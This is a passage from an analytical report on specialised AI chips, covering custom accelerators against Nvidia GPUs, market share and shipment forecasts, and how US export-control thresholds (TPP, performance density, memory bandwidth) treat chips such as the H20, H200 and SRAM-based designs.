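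A company that passes the test need not design its own chip. Anthropic, for example, can get much of the saving by renting chips that Google and Amazon have already paid to develop.

### Flexibility has a price

Custom chips leave buyers less protected against changes in AI models. Designers have to fix the circuits long before customers stop using the chip, and models keep changing in the meantime. Mixture-of-experts models, very long contexts and reasoning models have each shifted the balance of arithmetic, memory and networking that chips need to provide.

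A GPU's resale value is one measure of this protection. Suppose a GPU costs $32,000 and its owner can sell it for 30% of that after three years, making its net cost $22,400. A custom chip costs $12,000 but has no resale value because nobody else can use it, so it saves the owner $10,400 rather than the full $20,000 difference in purchase price. If new models force the owner to replace the custom chip halfway through the three years, the owner pays $24,000 for the two chips, which is $1,600 more than the GPU's net cost.

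The risk rises with specialisation. A TPU can load a new model, and Google can rent spare TPUs to other companies, which works much like resale. Etched's original transformer-only chip and Taalas's one-model chip can't be repurposed in this way, which may be why Etched broadened its design before shipping any chips.

A company that develops its own models has an advantage in designing specialised chips, because it knows what it intends to train next. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explains that off-the-shelf accelerators often have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, and that designing the chip and model together removes the mismatch. However, designing them together also means that the company's last chip partly constrains its next model.

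### Leaving Nvidia's software

Most AI researchers write code for Nvidia GPUs, directly or through tools that work best on them. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, comes with libraries tuned over years, and a company that switches to another chip has to rewrite its kernels, retest its models and find engineers who know the new hardware. Switching can go badly, as Golden and colleagues found in a year and a half of work on Groq's machines.

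Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives a measure of the lock-in. It projects that Nvidia's chips will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions of accelerators in research papers in 2026, or about 91%. Air Street invests in AI companies, but a more basic limitation is that the largest developers publish little about their hardware, so the count describes open research, where people run many different programs on small numbers of chips.

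Software lock-in is a much stronger reason for small buyers to stay with Nvidia than for the biggest buyers, because the cost of moving software to a new chip is spread over all the chips a company buys. If the move takes 100 engineers two years, and each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the total is $100 million. That adds a negligible $100 per chip for a company buying a million chips, but $100,000 per chip, several times the price of a GPU, for a company buying a thousand.

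Anthropic's mix of chips supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs making up the rest. OpenAI was larger but still ran mostly on Nvidia chips, so size makes it possible for a company to move away from Nvidia but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How much of the market custom chips have

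The best comparison of chip designers is by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit peak by that of an H100. An Ironwood TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Combining this with Epoch AI's estimates for each designer gives an approximate breakdown for the end of 2025:

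| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 million | about 65% |
| Google (TPU) | almost 4 million | about 20% |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | about 0.9 million | about 5% |
| AMD, Huawei and others | about 2 million | about 10% |

Custom chips therefore provided about a quarter of the capacity, and Google's chips provided most of that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the other big American cloud companies still got most of their capacity from Nvidia.

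Shipment forecasts look much better for custom chips. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, predicts that they will overtake GPUs in 2027, with 15.3 million of the 26.0 million units shipped. The bank JPMorgan made similar forecasts in September and October. 李 (2026) reports the first on a Chinese financial site, in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU*, and 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU* reports the second. The research firm Omdia expects the crossover in 2028, according to IT之家's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026).

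| Forecaster | Custom chips as a share of accelerators shipped |
|---|---|
| Omdia, August 2026 | 51% in 2028 |
| JPMorgan, September 2026 | 41% in 2026, 54% in 2027, 55% in 2028 |
| JPMorgan, October 2026 | 32% in 2025, 56% in 2027 |
| DIGITIMES, October 2026 | 46% in 2026, 59% in 2027 |

Omdia forecasts a total of 20.6 million chips for 2028, well below what DIGITIMES and JPMorgan expect for 2027, so the forecasters are evidently counting different things. JPMorgan's September figures level off after 2027, which doesn't look like specialised chips starting to replace GPUs in general.

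Unit counts overstate the computing power of custom chips, since many of them are small. One GB200 has almost the peak performance of four Trainium2s. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that Google may pass Nvidia in units, and adds that this would not necessarily be a problem for Nvidia.

GPUs keep a narrow lead over custom chips when measured by power. *'AI 제국' 흔들리자… 자체칩 개발 속도 높이는 구글·아마존·MS* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reports a breakdown of future contracts in gigawatts that JPMorgan published in November. Nvidia had 39%, AMD 15% and custom chips about 46%. The article compares Nvidia's 39% with the 85% of the accelerator market it held in mid-2025 and concludes that its share will fall by more than half. The direction of the change is clear enough, but its size is uncertain because the 39%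 describes contracts for future power capacity and the 85% describes the market at the time.

### The company programmes

Google is far ahead of the other big cloud companies in developing its own AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls its TPU programme the most mature of the group. DIGITIMES expects Google to ship 8.0 million TPUs in 2027, more than twice as many as in 2026, and Nvidia to ship 9.1 million GPUs. Google's supply agreement with Broadcom runs until 2031.

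Amazon comes second. It told investors in February 2026 that customers had taken all its Trainium2 capacity. The next chip, Trainium3, had become generally available in December 2025. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer, so the Trainium programme depends heavily on one buyer.

Microsoft and Meta have their own chips, Maia and MTIA, but Epoch AI leaves these out of its ownership figures because the two companies make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon do. Both are large enough to pass the volume test easily, yet they still buy mainly from Nvidia. Reaching break-even volume therefore does not reliably predict that a company will switch to its own chips.

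In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom. Channel Insider's *Why Anthropic’s Chips Matter for the Channel* mentions it alongside Meta's programme and reports that the French developer Mistral is considering its own chip.

Anthropic's chip project went from rumour to hiring within months. In April, according to Cherney and Seetharaman, the company had no design and no dedicated team. In July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) still described the plan as early-stage. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building an in-house team to design chips and models together (The Standard, *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*, 2026).

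An unconfirmed October report, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, describes a chip that Broadcom would help design and Samsung would manufacture, with an initial run of about 200,000. At that volume, a $500 million design adds $2,500 to the cost of each chip. This is affordable if the chip saves as much as an Ironwood does, but the run would not break even if Nvidia cut its margin and the development costs doubled.

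The run would also be small by Anthropic's standards. At the reported 1,300 watts each, 200,000 chips would draw 260 megawatts, or roughly half a gigawatt with the rest of the data centre included. The Next Web's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic has contracted for 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and its deal with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts more. According to its prospectus, Anthropic plans to use four kinds of chip (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs), so its own would be a fifth.

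### What buyers say they want

Supply is the reason given most often for Anthropic's interest in designing its own chips. Cherney and Seetharaman link that interest to a shortage of AI chips, and The Standard gives the same reason for the new team. A custom chip would only partly solve the problem, because it would also need HBM, circuit boards and packaging materials, all of which DIGITIMES expects to be in short supply in 2027. Using Samsung's factories would at least avoid the queue at TSMC.

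The clearest motive for building specialised inference chips is to cut costs. In *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, Liu (2026) interprets the project as an attempt to make Claude cheaper to run, with top performance a lower priority. The reported specification fits this interpretation, as the chip would do about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and deliver roughly 9% more performance per watt than an H100, a GPU from 2022.

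JPMorgan lists power among the reasons that cloud companies design their own chips, along with performance, cost per token and less dependence on GPU supply. But the chips' specifications show little power advantage. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give Google's TPUs about 7% more peak performance per megawatt than the mix of Nvidia GPUs then in use, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 20% less. Nvidia's GB200 does better than both on this measure. A custom chip could still use less energy per answer if it reached a higher share of its peak performance, but specifications alone don't show whether it does.

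Some companies want a better price from Nvidia, and designing their own chip could help them negotiate one. OpenAI's chip "is viewed as a strategic tool" for negotiating with suppliers, according to a Reuters report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). This is plausible because a company that plans to buy a million GPUs at $30,000 each will spend $30 billion, so a 1.7% discount would pay for a $500 million design even if the company never made the chip in large numbers.

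These accounts refer to utilisation only indirectly, through Anthropic's wish to make its models run more efficiently and the mismatch between standard chips and particular models. None gives low MFU in training as a reason for designing a chip. Most of buyers' reasons for turning to custom chips would remain even if every GPU ran at 60% utilisation. Companies don't disclose all their reasons, and "performance" may include some concern about idle hardware, but the public evidence gives the original forecast little support.

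The motives also differ in how long they will last. A price cut by Nvidia would weaken the cost motive, and more factories would weaken the supply motive. A company that develops its own chip to bargain for cheaper GPUs has less reason to use that chip if the bargaining succeeds. An efficiency gain that GPUs couldn't match would be the most durable reason to specialise.

### GPUs keep absorbing the specialised features

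Nvidia can copy much of what specialised chips offer. Its GPUs gained tensor cores in 2017, 8-bit arithmetic for transformers with the H100 and 4-bit arithmetic with Blackwell. It has also adopted Groq's SRAM chips, and AMD plans to adopt Taalas's technology.

Nvidia can spread the cost of developing a feature over far more chips than a small designer can. If it spends $500 million on a feature and ships 9.1 million GPUs in a year, the feature costs about $55 per GPU. If Anthropic spent the same amount for a run of 200,000 chips, the feature would cost $2,500 per chip. A specialised idea that helps most AI customers is therefore likely to end up in GPUs. A small designer is safer with a feature that Nvidia's other customers would not want, but the market for that feature is smaller.

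Custom chips are meanwhile coming to resemble GPUs. Data Center Dynamics, again citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's first chip would combine a systolic array with high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia's chips do. This describes Nvidia's chips only loosely, but the basic design is similar, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium share it.

The main difficulty in reading the market forecasts is that "custom" refers to who ordered a chip, not how specialised it is. If Google ships 8 million programmable TPUs that can train and run almost any model, the market will have more chip designers than if Nvidia sold all the GPUs, but its hardware may be no more specialised. Custom chips reaching 59% of shipments in 2027 would therefore confirm the forecast of a custom-chip boom but leave the forecast of a move to narrower hardware largely untested.

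### The opposite forecast: AI returns to the CPU

In 2019 Beidi Chen and colleagues at Rice University published SLIDE, a method for training neural networks on general-purpose processors instead of more specialised ones. They reported that it trained a network 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core CPU as standard software did on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Later work with Intel raised the advantage to as much as seven times.

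Many of a network's units output zero, or close to it, for any given input. A GPU normally calculates all of them anyway, because it is so good at large, regular multiplications. SLIDE instead sorts the units into hash tables, where units likely to respond to similar inputs share an entry. For each input, it looks up the matching entries and calculates only those units. The lookups jump around in memory, which suits a CPU better than a GPU.

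If training AI on CPUs had become widespread, compute governance would have been much harder. Restrictions on AI accelerators would not have covered the CPUs in ordinary servers, and restrictions on CPUs would have affected nearly every industry. Buyers could have turned to a large second-hand market, and existing supercomputers could have been used to train AI almost immediately. Intel and AMD, which dominate CPU design, would have mattered more to regulators than Nvidia.

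The method did not spread. Its main result came from a task with 670,000 possible product labels, which is close to an ideal case because almost all of the output units are irrelevant to any one example. Other networks have fewer inactive units, the best hash function depends on the type of data, and nobody knew whether the speedup would hold on thousands of machines. The CPU system in the original comparison was also no cheaper than the GPU.

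SLIDE's idea of skipping most of a model's parameters for each input has been more successful than SLIDE itself. Mixture-of-experts models do this too, but they skip whole experts at a time, which leaves large matrix multiplications that accelerators handle well. This let model designers reduce computation without changing hardware. Designers tend to adapt algorithms to the hardware that most people already own, which should worry both CPU enthusiasts and companies planning very narrow chips.

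### What would change the forecast

Use of custom chips will almost certainly keep growing, given the contracts that Google, Amazon and Anthropic have signed. But outside fast inference, there is little evidence on whether buyers will want chips much more specialised than a GPU.

Repeat orders would be the best sign. A first order may be an experiment or a negotiating tactic, but a customer who buys a second generation of a transformer-only or SRAM-based chip has seen how the first one performed. Another strong sign would be such a chip efficiently running a new model that appeared after the chip's design was final. If Google specialises the 8t and 8i further, until the inference chip can no longer train models well, one of the best-informed buyers will have decided that specialisation is worth the loss of flexibility.

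A cut in Nvidia's prices would be a useful natural experiment on why buyers order custom chips. If Nvidia reduced its margin towards Broadcom's and custom orders held up, buyers would have to be choosing those chips for something other than price. If orders collapsed, most of the boom would have come from buyers trying to avoid Nvidia's margin.

The forecast should fall if Anthropic stops after its first run, if OpenAI's Jalapeño remains a small part of a mostly Nvidia fleet, or if a change in model design leaves a company with a large stock of chips that nobody will rent. Better GPU software would also lower it, especially if programs like TileRT came to support many models and larger batches. Shipment totals are weaker evidence than any of these, unless they are broken down by what the chips can run.

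## Testing whether an export rule catches a specialised chip

A government that wants to restrict AI chips has to describe them in terms an exporter can check before shipping. "Specialised" is a poor legal category because specialisation is a matter of degree, and "custom" only identifies who ordered the chip. The United States uses numerical thresholds instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, introduced them in October 2022 and has revised them several times. They appear on its control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090.

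### How the rule sorts chips

The entry applies to processors of almost any design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives its wording, with GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, programmable logic and ASICs among the examples. An official who classifies a chip therefore doesn't need to know how specialised it is. She calculates its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density:

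TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

TPP is calculated from a chip's peak speed on dense matrices, without the doubling that Nvidia's data sheets show for sparse ones. Multiplying that speed by the bit length makes different number formats comparable, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

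The die area includes only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. SRAM on the processor counts towards the area, but HBM doesn't because it sits on separate memory dies.

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
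| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Any other combination | | outside both |

Category a covers the most powerful chips, and category b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems. An exporter needs a licence to send a chip in either category to China, but for category b the exporter can take an easier route by notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

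The list of countries has changed more often than the thresholds. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds.

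An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The custom chips from earlier sections also exceed the threshold. Google's Ironwood, at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 36,912, and Amazon's Trainium2 has a TPP of over 10,000.

### Gaming cards and other bystanders

A chip falls into neither category if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker did not design or market it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,280, too high for this exemption. For China, Nvidia made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700 and a performance density of about 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and performance density would fall into category a, but the entry does not cover the RTX 4090 D because it is a gaming card.

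The export rule also spares products it wasn't aimed at partly because of their purpose, which performance figures don't show. When a company feared that the rule would cover network routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. It also said that it doesn't classify DNA sequencers as computers.

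### Why BIS dropped the interconnect limit

The original 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. The reasoning for the second condition was that training a large model takes many chips working together, and slow links would make them much less useful.

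Nvidia responded by slowing the links. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 GB per second and sold the slower chip in China as the A800, and it slowed the H100's links to make the H800. Both chips kept their original arithmetic speed, so the H800 had the same TPP as an H100, but it was still legal to export. Engineers can run much of the data transfer at the same time as computation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

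In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had learned of chips outside the controls with nearly the same capability for training AI models. It removed the interconnect condition and made TPP sufficient by itself. (Confusingly, one of its replies to commenters says that it was keeping the interconnect parameter, but the revised entry doesn't contain one.)

BIS added performance density to close another gap. With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.4, the same as the H100's, so it would remain in category a. If the manufacturer divided it into ten, however, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, too low for the rule to cover at any density. The buyer would then have to connect ten times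 as many chips, which would add to the time they spend waiting.

The odd-looking threshold of 5.92 makes sense given the A100, a GPU with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.04. Both limits for category a are just below those figures.

### How the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. That is below 2,400, so only the lines of the table that start at 1,600 could apply. The H20's die is 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, but most of its arithmetic units are switched off. Its density is therefore 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 that would put it in category b.

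Nvidia's H20 falls about 1% below the TPP threshold, and Nvidia gave up very little besides arithmetic speed to get it there. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at 4.0 TB per second against 3.35 TB. Its links to other GPUs run at 900 GB per second, the same as the H100's and a speed that the 2022 rule would have discouraged.

### Chips built around SRAM

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, which keeps a model's parameters in SRAM, does 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 9,600, so it is in category a whatever its size.

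An older Groq chip shows why the rule takes the highest result. At 16 bits it does 188 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 3,008. The chip's area is 725 square millimetres, so its density is 4.1, and those figures would put it in category b. At 8 bits it does 750 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000, which puts it in category a.

Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for its wafer-sized processor. At 16 bits, this would be a TPP of 2 million. If the figure assumes sparse matrices and the dense peak is only a tenth of it, the TPP is still 200,000. The density would then be about 4.3, which is too low for the second line of the table, but the rule covers a chip with a TPP that large whatever its density.

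The rule catches the SRAM and wafer-scale chips now on sale, but it would work less well against a chip designed to avoid it. When an LPU generates text for one user, its memory can supply data fast enough for only 300 trillion operations per second, a quarter of the chip's peak. A designer could remove slightly more than three quarters of the multipliers, as Nvidia in effect did with the H20, and the chip would still use nearly all of its memory bandwidth. Its TPP would be just under 2,400, and on a die larger than 750 square millimetres its performance density would be under 3.2. The chip would then fall outside both of the rule's categories, with 37 times the memory bandwidth of an H20.

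Such a chip would be bad at serving many users at once, and running a 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 of them. It would still be good for giving very fast answers, which is the main use of SRAM designs.

The rule also requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in category a unless certain facts show otherwise, such as a transistor count below 30 billion in the finished package. SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit, so this chip's 500 MB would use 24 billion before counting its multipliers, and the presumption would probably apply. But a BIS-approved designer could overcome it by attesting to the chip's TPP and density, which would both be low enough to keep it out of category a.

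Taalas's HC1 has one model built into the silicon. That model has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 billion operations per token, so 17,000 tokens per second come to about 270 trillion operations per second. If the longer number in each multiplication has 8 bits, the chip has a TPP of about 2,200 and a density of 2.7, both slightly below the thresholds. An official would need the theoretical peak, which may be higher than this estimate from measured output. Still, one of the world's fastest chips for its task is quite possibly exempt. That may be the right result, since the chip can only run a small model from 2024.

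### What TPP misses about useful work

TPP measures a chip's peak performance, and the earlier sections showed how far useful output can fall below that peak. A regulator who sets a limit in TPP therefore doesn't know how much work the permitted chips will do. If a GPU and a specialised chip both have a TPP of 2,368, but the GPU runs at 35% utilisation and the specialised chip at 90%, the specialised chip does 2.6 times as much work.

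For work limited by arithmetic, this problem is bounded because a chip can't exceed its rated TPP. An H100 at 35% utilisation delivers 0.35 × 15,832 = 5,541 in units of TPP, while an H20 at 100% would deliver only 2,368. The H100's utilisation would have to fall below 15% before an H20 at 100% could match it, and most causes of such low utilisation, such as broken machines and pipeline gaps, would also affect a cluster of H20s.

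A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. At 60% utilisation, an H20 delivers an effective total processing performance of 1,421, so about four of them replace one H100 at 35%. Training then costs more in chips, electricity and networking, but the classification doesn't limit how many exempt chips a customer may buy.

The ceiling doesn't effectively restrict text generation, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed. A chip running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits has to read 70 GB for each token, so memory bandwidth allows an H100 at most 48 tokens per second for one user and an H20 at most 57. The H20's maximum is 19% higher, although it has 15% of the H100's TPP.

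The H20 loses its lead as users are added. If we ignore the KV cache, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and can't produce more than 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 catches up at about 44 users, and its maximum output is 6.7 times the H20's. Long conversations shift the advantage back towards the H20, because reading the KV cache takes a lot of bandwidth and little arithmetic. Ranking the chips by TPP alone would therefore be right for a busy service with short answers and wrong for a small one with long answers.

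### The H20 dispute

This weakness became a political issue in April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government now required a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials had told Nvidia directly and had not changed the published thresholds, so a company that read only ECCN 3A090 would still have concluded that the H20 was exempt.

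People who wanted to restrict the H20 argued that it was more valuable than its TPP suggested, because reasoning models and reinforcement learning had made fast text generation much more important since 2023. Their opponents pointed to the chip's low arithmetic performance. They also argued that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia would buy Huawei's chips and write their software for them, so American firms would lose the market and a rival would develop faster.

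The calculation above supports the first group's view of the chip, since for generation the H20 was comparable to a GPU that the government had banned. It doesn't settle whether a ban was wise, because that depends on how fast Huawei could have replaced the H20s.

The government changed its mind within months, saying in July 2025 that it would grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip.

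### From the H20 to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell much stronger GPUs, the H200 and the MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and its memory bandwidth is 20% higher, so the H200 is not the safer of the two under any reading of the earlier dispute.

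The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. The H200 stayed in category a and still needed a licence. BIS would normally have refused one before, but now it would consider each application if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is the ordinary kind of memory chip, and HBM is made of it. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so the limits are just above an existing product, as they were with the A100.

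Applicants also had to meet conditions meant to protect American buyers and keep the chips away from the Chinese military:

- Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- The Chinese customer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely.
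- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment and confirm the specifications.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision by saying that controls should change along with technology and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reproduces his statement. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly called it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

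Critics of the H200 sales to China wanted export controls to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead, and they thought the sales defeated that purpose. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, blames "relentless lobbying" by Nvidia and stresses that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

Beijing restricted the imports, so neither side's predictions were tested in the way it might have expected. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were negligible. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was thought to have an American allowance of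 up to 100,000 chips, most of which it had to keep outside the mainland.

In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

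The Chinese government was evidently willing to turn away American chips, which counts against the argument that American sales would keep China dependent on them. Its refusal also meant that the H200 did less to strengthen Chinese AI in 2026 than critics feared. The American thresholds don't explain either outcome.

### The separate limit on HBM

Since December 2024 the United States has also controlled exports of HBM sold by itself. The control covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2. This density is the bandwidth in GB per second divided by the area of the memory package or stack in square millimetres. An HBM3 stack that delivers 819 GB per second on about 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.4, so the control covers it.

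*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the threshold for the near-total ban at 3.3 instead of 2. The two numbers are compatible because a licence exception allows exports of some older memory between them on strict conditions. CSIS expects HBM2, which dates from 2016, to remain available for uses other than AI and everything newer to be unavailable.

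According to CSIS, the control was meant to hold back Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend by leaving them short of fast memory. It works by lowering the utilisation of chips that the United States can't stop China from designing. No other part of the rules relies so directly on the gap between peak and achieved performance.

But the limit doesn't apply to HBM packaged with a processor, if processing is the main function of the package. Because of that exclusion, a Chinese company could for several months legally buy an H20 with 96 GB of HBM3 attached, but not the same memory by itself. The limit doesn't cover SRAM either, so a chip like the LPU needs no controlled memory.

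### Limits on memory bandwidth

The obvious fix is to add a memory bandwidth limit for whole chips, and the 2026 policy on the H200 already contains one. A limit of about 2,000 GB per second would catch the H20, at 4,000, but not gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, at about 1,800. However, the RTX 5090 is only just below that limit, and gaming cards with faster memory could soon exceed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the traffic between the processor and its DRAM chips, so the LPU's 150,000 GB per second of SRAM bandwidth doesn't count. With a TPP of 9,600, an LPU would pass both numerical tests for the more lenient treatment, even though its SRAM bandwidth is 23 times the limit. It might still be ineligible because the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, before Nvidia launched the LPU, but excluding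 chips by date is a temporary fix.

Counting SRAM would also catch chips the rule isn't meant to cover. Every modern processor has SRAM caches that move trillions of bytes per second, so ordinary server CPUs could exceed a limit written for HBM. A regulator could count SRAM only when a chip has more than, say, 200 MB of it. That would include the LPU and the older Groq chip, but some server CPUs have larger caches, so the rule would also need another test, such as a minimum TPP.

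### Benchmarks of real workloads

A regulator could test a chip's useful work directly instead of guessing how arithmetic and memory combine. The exporter would run a standard model on the chip, and the regulator would set a limit in tokens per second. American laboratories already have to check the specifications of H200s before export, so part of the testing system exists.

But benchmark scores depend heavily on software. For example, the TileRT program tripled the best 8-bit speed on Nvidia's B200s without any change to the hardware. A chip that scored half the limit on the day of export could score well over it a few months later, and the exporter would not have broken any rule. Exporters would also have a reason to tune their software badly before the test.

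A specialised chip may not be able to run the test. Even Llama was hard to get working on Groq's machines, and the HC1 can run only the model it was built with. If the regulator let each company choose a model that suits its chip, she would lose the common standard that made a benchmark attractive.

TPP has none of these problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the theoretical maximum, which it takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims, so anyone with a data sheet can check it, and it doesn't change after export. Benchmarks would be more useful for setting thresholds than for classifying individual chips. If tests showed that a new type of chip did five times as much work per unit of TPP as a GPU, BIS could set a lower TPP limit for that type.

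### Rules by intended use

The exemption for gaming cards already depends on what a chip is for. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network.

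Twelve million TPP is 758 H100s or 1,250 LPUs. The LPUs would have 74 times the memory bandwidth of the H100s but about 1% of their memory capacity. They would generate text much faster with a model that fitted in their memory, while the H100s could hold far larger models and train them. A limit on total TPP therefore permits very different amounts of AI depending on the chips, and which chip allows more depends on the task.

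Use-based rules can in principle distinguish training from inference, which is usually impossible from the hardware alone. But the same GPU can be used to recommend videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, so someone has to monitor what the customer does after the sale.

### Are specialised chips easier to define?

Some extremely specialised chips are easier to test against an export rule. One company complained to BIS in 2023 that a programmable chip has no inherent calculating capability, because that depends on how the customer configures it. A fixed-function chip doesn't have this ambiguity. Bitcoin mining chips are easy to exclude because TPP counts only multiplications followed by additions, and they do hardly any. If AI companies all moved to chips that could run only transformers, a regulator could define those by their function too, but Etched dropped the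 transformer-only restriction before it shipped anything.

The ratio of memory bandwidth to TPP helps show whether one threshold fits all the chips that companies do buy. The more this ratio varies from chip to chip, the less you can tell from a chip's TPP how fast it can generate text.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth per unit of TPP (GB per second) |
|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t, for training | 0.13 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.21 |
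| Google TPU 8i, for inference | 0.21 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.28 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 15.6 |

The big custom chips all have a ratio of TPP to bandwidth close to the H100's. Google's inference TPU has the same ratio, because its 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP along with its bandwidth. BIS can therefore treat these chips much as it treats GPUs, and their mild specialisation makes them neither easier nor harder to define.

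The two chips are outliers for different reasons. The LPU's ratio, 74 times the H100's, comes from real specialisation. The H20 is a GPU, and its ratio comes from the rule, because Nvidia cut the one thing the rule measured. Any single threshold gives designers a reason to cut what it measures, and a market with more kinds of chip gives them more ways to do so. A regulator who expects SRAM designs to spread would need at least a second threshold, for memory, that applies to the whole chip and counts the SRAM that holds a model's parameters. The regulator would also have to revise that threshold as designs changed, as BIS has already done with TPP.

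## Measuring whether specialisation concentrates the supply chain

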